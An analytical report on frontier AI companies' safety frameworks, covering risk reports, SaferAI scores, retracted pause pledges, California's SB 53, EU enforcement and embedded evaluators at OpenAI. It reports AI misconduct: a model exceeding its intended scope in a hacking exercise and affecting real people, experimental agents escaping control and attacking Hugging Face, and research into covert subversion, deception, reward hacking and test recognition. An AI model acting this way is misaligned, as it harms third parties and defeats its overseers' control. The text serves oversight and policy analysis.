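The report also shows that the defenses are weakest against unknown, pervasive misalignment. Anthropic considers catastrophe from this kind only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, compared with "likely to be mitigated" for known or situation-dependent misalignment. Its main doubts include that its models may have more covert ability, and may recognize tests more often, than it believes. No published score determined Anthropic's decision to raise its overall risk rating from very low to low, and it notes that the evidence could still plausibly support very low.

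### METR's October review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

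The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes. The company doesn't appear to have published a reply.

METR's agreement offers limited reassurance because it rests on models' limited capabilities, and that argument gets weaker with every new model. Anthropic's policy allows early cases to rely heavily on what models can't do, but Anthropic expects later cases to draw on monitoring, restricted access and evidence about propensity. METR's view seems to be that this other evidence isn't yet strong enough to replace the argument from limited capabilities.

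Some of the evidence about propensity is unfavorable. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), and its actions affected real people and organizations. This wasn't the kind of sabotage the threshold describes, and the conditions differed from ordinary use. But if Anthropic had set a limit beforehand on unsanctioned actions in tests like this one, readers could tell whether Mythos 5 had passed. Without a limit, Anthropic can investigate the behavior, as it did, and fit the findings into its case as known misalignment with low expected harm.

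### What would count as failing

A written argument is better suited to misalignment than any single test now available. It can combine evidence about what a model can do, what it tends to do and what would stop it. A reviewer can also identify the claim the argument depends on most, as METR did in October. A company that replaced the argument with a pass mark on one honesty benchmark would be easier to check but would know less about the danger.

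Arguments may also make companies more candid. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic thinks its old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or a pause. Now that crossing a threshold has smaller consequences, Anthropic has told investors that it may soon cross one. But it told the public that the speed-up was below two while writing privately that it might be higher, so the temptation to choose milder wording remains.

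A weak argument has no set consequence. METR concluded in May that the February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. Based on that report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the claim. It accepted the claim because of evidence that arrived after Opus 4.6 came out, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. In October, METR again found the argument inadequate but the conclusion probably right. Anthropic's policy didn't require the company to change what it was doing with the models in either case.

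Waiting to see what happens after release worked for Opus 4.6 because the model turned out not to be dangerous in this way. Waiting is a poor method for a threat defined by irreversible damage.

Without a single decisive test, a developer could still argue that its model is safe if it said in advance which results would refute its main claims. If Larkfield used its model to help build the next one, its staff could secretly insert 200 harmful changes into the code and commit to restricting the model's access if monitoring caught fewer than 190. Another team could train a model with a hidden aim and see whether the people who run the alignment tests find it. A failure in either exercise would refute a specific claim, identified beforehand, that the argument relies on. Passing both would not prove that the real model was safe, since real sabotage may be subtler than anything the staff invent.

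The company would also have to decide beforehand what it will do if an outside reviewer finds the case inadequate, even if the reviewer agrees with its conclusion. A reasonable minimum would be extra restrictions until the company repairs the argument. The case also needs an expiry date, which should depend on the pace of research. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with separate analyses when it releases or uses a significantly more capable model. If its models now improve twice as fast as before, a six-month-old argument about what they can't do is as out of date as a year-old one used to be.

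## Whether the frameworks bind their authors

Critics who call the frameworks "paper compliance" may mean that the texts are too vague to break, that companies rewrite them when they become inconvenient, or that companies don't do what they wrote. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the first is hard to reconcile with the other two. A company can't breach a text that requires nothing of it, and has no reason to rewrite it. If companies have done both, some of the wording must have required something of them.

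### Twelve texts against 65 criteria

The most detailed study of the commitments in these frameworks is SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, weighted by importance. The criteria come from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a company gets 0 percent if its framework never mentions the practice, 25 percent for a partial treatment, 50 percent for a structured one with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Two researchers produced the first scores, two others checked them for consistency, and SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores.

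| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analyzing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
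| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Every peer's best practice | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The bottom row describes a company that doesn't exist, one that has adopted the best provision any competitor has written on each criterion. The four groups of criteria count equally, so its overall score is

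(47 + 39 + 54 + 75) / 4 ≈ 54

A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying promises others have already made. Companies have the most to copy in governance, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal audits. Copying would achieve the lowest score in risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has worked out the methods yet. On 16 of the criteria, a company outside the five leading developers has the best score. That may be because ambitious promises are easier to make when a company's models are nowhere near dangerous.

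The findings on risk tolerance best support the charge that the frameworks are vague. A full statement of tolerance specifies how likely a harm of a given size may be before the company stops. No company has written one, and all scored below 25 percent. Meta came closest, at 22 percent, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. xAI gives a size of harm, more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but only for misuse. Google DeepMind sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment. OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers but leaves out the probability, so releasing a model with a one-in-ten chance of causing such harm would fit its definition as well as releasing one with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

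Much of the wording also leaves the decision open. Companies write that they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause, or will act "as appropriate". Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the best score, 50 percent, on the promise to halt work when safeguards fall short. OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical level but didn't address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta's promise applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the harm. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which doesn't commit it to act.

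Other passages are specific enough that a company could clearly violate them. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether a model goes ahead. Anthropic earned full marks for its testing schedule, Naver promised tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold, and G42 promised an external audit every year. OpenAI set its Critical level for AI self-improvement at a generational advance, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. So most statements about how dangerous a model is allowed to be are vague, but some of the promises about schedules, audits and who decides are not. Outsiders can detect late testing far more easily than the release of a model that is too dangerous.

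A framework with exact thresholds still loses points for lacking a risk committee, so a score of 18 percent doesn't mean that 18 percent of the promises are testable. SaferAI chose its standards as an aspiration, and older industries took decades to reach them. A company gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. The researchers scored only what companies wrote, and on that basis Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which also considers practice, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the pause commitment.

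### Having a framework and having none

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index grades companies' practices as well as their documents. Seven reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, so the grades don't reflect the break-in at Hugging Face or anything OpenAI did afterward. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

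The four companies without a framework did worse. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, helped by their dedicated safety teams and by signing general pledges, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute attributes the three Chinese companies' ratings largely to their country's regulation rather than to their own initiative on safety.

Publishing a framework doesn't reliably separate careful companies from careless ones, though. xAI, which has published one, scored 0.65 across all six areas of the index, on a scale where 2.0 is a C. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had not, scored 0.88 and 0.87. The reviewers saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Its framework did give critics statements to compare with its conduct, whereas DeepSeek has made no promises that critics could hold it to.

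### Promises that depend on competitors

The index also supports the claim about revision. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments built a lasting alternative.

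Many of these changes involve clauses about competitors. The table combines the provisions SaferAI quotes with Williams and Freund's history of Anthropic's provisions.

| Text | How competitors affect the company's duties |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
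| Meta, February 2025 | A model must "uniquely" enable a harm before the strictest response applies |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may justify a release by how little the model adds to the risk from competitors' models |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It recommends the stronger measures to the whole industry, and adopts them itself only if others do or if it has a clear lead |

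Each clause is reasonable in one respect, since a company that holds to a fixed standard while others ignore it may lose customers and influence without making anyone safer. But if every company sets its standard by what its rivals do, one company's lapse lowers the standard for all of them. OpenAI must at least stay more protective than the rival, but SaferAI found no stated method in Google DeepMind's text for weighing the added risk, so outsiders can't tell how far that company could relax its standard.

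Other revisions removed specific wording without explanation. Google DeepMind's earlier framework used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerously fast AI research, but the September 2025 version refers only to "historical rates". It also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped its promise of outside testing for its safeguards.

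The best evidence that a company dropped a rule because it had become inconvenient also comes from xAI. Its February draft set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework in August omitted them. This timing doesn't prove a motive, since xAI had labeled the text a draft and may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen. But SaferAI found no clear justification for the changes. The timing of Anthropic's change to its rules on theft by insiders raises the same suspicion, although Anthropic did give reasons.

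Companies have also revised their frameworks to cover more. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models, and Meta expanded its account of how it identifies risks. Counting revisions is therefore a poor way to tell whether companies are retreating from their commitments.

### Anthropic gives up its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic said it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped that promise. It also reduced protecting model weights against theft by states, which the old policy had presented as Anthropic's own commitment, to a recommendation to the industry.

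Anthropic calls this a collective action problem because the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic paused development to build protections and the others didn't, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be worse off than if Anthropic had kept going.

This is close to an admission that the company revised the rule because it was about to apply. Holden Karnofsky, who had popularized if-then commitments, led the rewrite at Anthropic. He saw no plausible way to reach the required security in time without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something with much the same effect. He thought the old rule required the wrong thing, and he would have changed it sooner. He also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. Many readers had taken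 the promise at face value, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but came to defend it with reservations. They describe three options for the company. It could have paused as promised and fallen behind. It could have used the promise's escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much its models added to the risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks, which they think was the best choice. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's better ones at a similar cost. They were also less troubled than others because they had never thought a pause likely.

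They still consider the loss real. Releasing a model without adequate protections used to mean publicly breaking a promise, and a pause would have been a credible warning. A risk report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies a release won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without adding transparency. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

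The collective-action argument depends on two judgments that outsiders can't test: that rivals wouldn't slow down in response to a pause, and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier does more good than its models do harm. Even if both are right, they justify making a pause conditional on what rivals do, but not leaving the condition vague. Karnofsky answers that a company seldom knows enough about its rivals' models and safeguards to commit to a precise rule. That is a serious difficulty, but the companies could reduce it by agreeing on what information to share with one another.

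So far, the frameworks have not bound the companies that wrote them. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of these proposals require several companies in several countries to stop together, on terms they can verify. None specifies what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would make those judgments. Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, says on the institute's summary page that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". Russell's claim goes further than Anthropic's policy, which allows the company to proceed at high risk if it explains itself but contains no plan to do so.

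*The MisAnthropic Statement*, the harshest public criticism, came out on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale. It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signers as a rare coalition. They include Machine Intelligence Research Institute president Nate Soares, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, and Guillaume Verdon, an advocate of faster AI development better known as Beff Jezos. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

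"Weakened" is an accurate description of the February change, but "quietly" is unfair. Anthropic announced the change and defended it at length, and SaferAI cites that explanation as an example for other companies to follow. The statement also doesn't specify which pledges it means, so readers can't check the accusation against the policy's text. It isn't independent of the index either, because its signatories include Max Tegmark, the institute's founder, and David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers. The index still ranks Anthropic first among the nine companies, with an overall grade of C+, although that ranking doesn't establish that Anthropic is safe.

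### What companies did when the rules applied

Frameworks have changed some releases, such as that of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic put under stronger protections. Karnofsky also believes that Anthropic wouldn't have made its models hard to jailbreak without something like its old policy, because doing so took work from many teams that had other priorities. He isn't neutral, but his praise is easier to believe because he is less positive about the policy's effect on security, where staff were confused about what the standard required.

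OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without proof that it was, and restricted internal work on Astra when it could no longer rule out Critical. In all of these cases the company added protections and then released the model, so none is an example of a company shelving a finished product because of its framework.

In a 2024 review, Anthropic reported lapses such as finishing its tests three days late. Few companies have published anything similar. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. It published the card in August.

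Two similar cases are harder to call breaches. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025, and said the first release had been experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't commit the company to publishing test results, and OpenAI's current framework commits it to doing so only for "major deployments", a term OpenAI interprets for itself.

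In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misaligned behavior that its framework requires at the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that a model needs those protections only if it can also work independently for long periods. The framework's text doesn't clearly settle the matter, and this ambiguity favors OpenAI because it both wrote the rule and interprets it.

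Most of the lapses that outsiders can establish therefore concern dates and documents, where the promises are most exact. Nobody has proved that a company released a model its framework forbade, but this is weak evidence of compliance because so few frameworks specify what they forbid.

Some of the strictest limits on releases in 2026 came from the US government. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release, citing national security. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, the concern was the model's cyber capabilities. They add that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities, and opened it to the public on July 9. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the company could have kept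 Fable 5 on the market without breaking any promise about cyberattacks.

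## Who can check from outside

California's approach depends on developers' safety frameworks, whereas the Commerce Department didn't need Anthropic's framework to have Claude Fable 5 suspended. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its main duties apply to developers that use very large amounts of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

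California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company defines its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, how it assesses whether a model has reached them, and what protections it then applies. The law therefore covers the tests only as something companies must describe. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill doesn't prescribe particular standards for what they write.

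California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same figures. Both figures are amounts of harm, and neither specifies what test score would be too high.

### What counts as a violation

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The section does not define a violation. Suppose Larkfield is now large enough for the law to apply, promises to run its twenty-network test before every release, and skips it for three models. A court could count one violation, three, or one for each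 day the models were on sale.

Larkfield's violation would at least be clear. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the state would first have to persuade a court that OpenAI had misread its own sentence. OpenAI also published a separate governance framework to meet legal requirements, but the rule about halting development at the Critical level is in its older Preparedness Framework. A promise that appears only in the older document might fall outside the law.

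The deadline for updating frameworks leaves another gap. According to the National Law Review, companies must review their frameworks every year and update them within 30 days of a material change. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. At that speed, a company could loosen a threshold internally and release a model before it had to update its framework.

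Someone also has to notice the violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers and requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns.

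*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarizes two laws on auditing that California has since passed. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors that companies may hire, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification and embedded auditors.

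AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends mandatory disclosure as the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. The clearest difference between the state laws is in reporting deadlines, though a shorter deadline only helps officials respond to an accident, not judge a test score. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, when it was still a bill, set a 72-hour deadline and did not protect whistleblowers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

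### A lawsuit that doesn't rest on the new law

In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, although it looked like the kind of event the law was for. The attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

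The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these allegations. If both counts are right, anyone relying on the company's disclosures could have known of only about a third of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators.

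The case concerns statements about supervision, which a court can compare with logs and staffing. It would be harder to bring a similar case over a statement that a model's risk was "sufficiently minimized".

### The incentive to write less

A company that can be fined for violating its own safety framework has a reason to write a vaguer one. Larkfield's framework bars the release of a model that breaches two networks. If Larkfield releases a model that breached three, the attorney general needs only that number from the company's files to prove a violation. If the framework had instead promised "appropriate safeguards" for models with elevated cyber risk, the state would have to argue about what was appropriate. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept them.

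The fine is probably too small to matter much. A company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the full duties apply to, takes in more than the maximum penalty every day:

$500 million / 365 ≈ $1.4 million

Legislators had cut that maximum from $10 million. But a proven violation would also embarrass the company and might help plaintiffs in other cases, so its lawyers may still prefer loose wording. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty five months after SB 53 took effect, which is consistent with an incentive to keep wording loose, though xAI may have had other reasons.

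California could regulate the form of a threshold and leave its level to the company. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists the level of detail expected of frameworks among the early choices that will shape the state's oversight for years. The state could require each threshold to come with a test, the test conditions, a cut-off score and a response. Omitting any of these would be a violation in itself, so vagueness would no longer protect the company. A company could still choose a cut-off that no model is likely to reach, but critics could see and challenge it, as they could with xAI's limit. For misalignment, where one score proves little, the state could ask the company which findings would refute its argument.

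SB 813 instead offers companies a reward for being audited. If someone sues a company over harm from AI, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the company's liability. A company that wants this benefit has some reason to write a framework that an auditor can check. The strength of that reason depends on what auditors have to examine, and the criteria for approving auditors aren't due until May 2027.

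### What the EU can demand

The EU's Code of Practice requires more than SB 53. Companies must set measurable risk tiers, with at least one beyond the model's current capabilities. They may use other criteria for risks that tiers don't suit, which could permit OpenAI's decision to set no worked-out tiers for manipulation. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs is presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the AI Act.

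On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those parts through its AI Office. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

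The AI Office's power to run evaluations could do the most to connect thresholds with tests, because the office doesn't have to wait for a company to publish a test. The UK AI Security Institute has no such power, and Anthropic didn't give it access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The AI Office would still have to compare its results with tiers that the company wrote. If a tier uses wording like OpenAI's "reasonably hardened targets", the office could run an excellent test on Astra's successor and still face a dispute over whether the target was hardened enough.

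Martino Lena worries about judgments that look like technical details. In some of Astra's capability tests, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, on the cautious assumption that the model could have done the tasks. A hypothetical model that solves 40 tasks out of 100, fails 40 and refuses 20 would score 60 percent under this rule, but 40 percent if refusals counted as failures. Whether it reached a 50 percent threshold would therefore depend on the scoring rule.

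She proposes that the AI Office publish a taxonomy of the points at which developers make such choices, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Each company would state what it decided at each point and why. The office could then compare companies and challenge the outliers without prescribing the answers. Companies could still give empty reasons, but it would be much harder for them to leave a choice out, which is now the easiest way to avoid defending it.

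### What happens to outsiders' findings

Independent evaluators can test some models without the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its recent reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as partnerships, and lists one on DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. Anyone can download versions of DeepSeek and Qwen and modify them so they no longer refuse requests. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, have not published safety frameworks, so some of the models that are easiest to test from outside have no company-set thresholds to test against.

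The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that outside findings had changed anything at the companies that do have frameworks. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible hazard under the companies' own frameworks.

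Casper and colleagues then checked whether companies had responded to 179 findings that met preset criteria for significant risk. A response counted if the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86 percent. They also documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

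The 86 percent probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or credited its own staff, counts as not having responded. Companies may also have fixed some flaws in a newer model without mentioning the report that prompted the fix. But when a company doesn't announce a fix, outsiders have to repeat the test to find out whether the flaw is still there.

Most of the frameworks' promises concern what a company will do after its own tests, and few commit it to act on outside criticism, such as METR's October review of Anthropic. Casper and colleagues recommend formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modeled on oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders examine AI less rigorously than they do consumer products or company accounts.

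At Larkfield, such a rule might apply when the independent laboratory finds that the model can breach two of the five networks the company has never seen. Larkfield would have 30 days to publish a reply, and the laboratory would then test the repaired version. This would help even if the laboratory couldn't block the release, because customers and regulators could see whether the second test had gone better than the first.

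### Four teams inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit evaluators on those terms, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

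OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. The organizations' announcements and the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show what the agreements cover.

| Organization | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly subvert OpenAI's control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
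| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, of the model's activity in training and tests, and of monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |
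| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Interpretability researchers on site, working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is more than most outsiders have seen, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it is not "employee-level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee may well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other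 employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends.

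The most important restriction on Transluce is that it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. If Transluce found similar behavior in an unreleased model, the board's Safety and Security Committee would receive the finding in an unredacted report, but the public would not see it. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee, but the terms it lists don't commit OpenAI to any particular response to its findings.

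OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also ask for time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication would help attackers. It could also improve on the record the Belfer Center found, if assessors describe each fix together with the finding that led to it.

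Independence is hard to secure in so small a field. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Three contributors to Carnegie's report on California have since moved, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to the state office that receives incident reports. OpenAI's protocols sensibly include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but strict rules would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

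Apollo's assessment is the closest of the four to a test that a company could fail. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that evaluators start from a developer's safety claims and try to verify or refute them. At OpenAI it will examine four:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
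- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

A single clear incident would refute the third claim. The second is looser, since OpenAI could dismiss a failed test as unrealistic or accept a passed one as strong enough. This approach gives companies a reason to be exact, because an evaluator can't confirm a vague claim and must say so in public. This counters the incentive that fines create.

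Outside evaluation only works if the evaluator sees enough to reach a conclusion. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo can at least explain the limits publicly, so readers are less likely to mistake an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

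### Checking the threshold itself

OpenAI says these first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. That is a reasonable priority after the summer's attack, but it means the four teams aren't checking whether OpenAI was right to rate a model High or Critical in biology or cybersecurity. Irregular's cyber tests are still the closest thing to an outside check on those ratings, but Irregular reports what a model can do and doesn't decide which level it has reached.

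Outside reviews at Anthropic have addressed the thresholds more directly. METR made its own estimate of whether the pace of progress there had doubled, and another review examined whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic had to decide both questions too, and readers could compare its answers with the reviewers' answers.

Anthropic still controlled how much of METR's evidence the public saw. Its policy commits the company to external review of risk reports once the automated-research threshold is met, but Anthropic decides when it has been met.

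## A procedure for tracing each risk to its test

Anyone with the published documents can check how far a named risk can be traced toward a test, without access to the model or company staff. They do this by filling in a table with one row per risk, or one row for each way a risk can happen if a document describes several. For example, Eticas describes three ways personal information can leak, so that risk needs three rows, one of which has no test.

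For each row, the rater looks for eight entries:

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker or other cause, the steps, and the model's part |
| Threshold | The exact wording |
| Test | Its name, the number of tasks and any departure from the standard version |
| Elicitation conditions | Safeguards on or off, tools, number of attempts, limits on time and tokens |
| Cut-off score | A number and the scale it applies to, or a rule for combining several tests |
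| Date fixed | When the company settled both the number and the scale, and who can confirm it |
| Result | The score, its margin of error, and how the testers counted refusals |
| Decision | What the company did, when, and who approved it |

Each entry also needs a source with a version or date, because the documents change. OpenAI edited its Astra system card on three dates within four weeks of the release, once to correct scores on a health benchmark. Galdon Clavell and colleagues set a good example by tying their result to the version of the taxonomy they used. The risk has been renamed, but its old identifier still leads to the new name.

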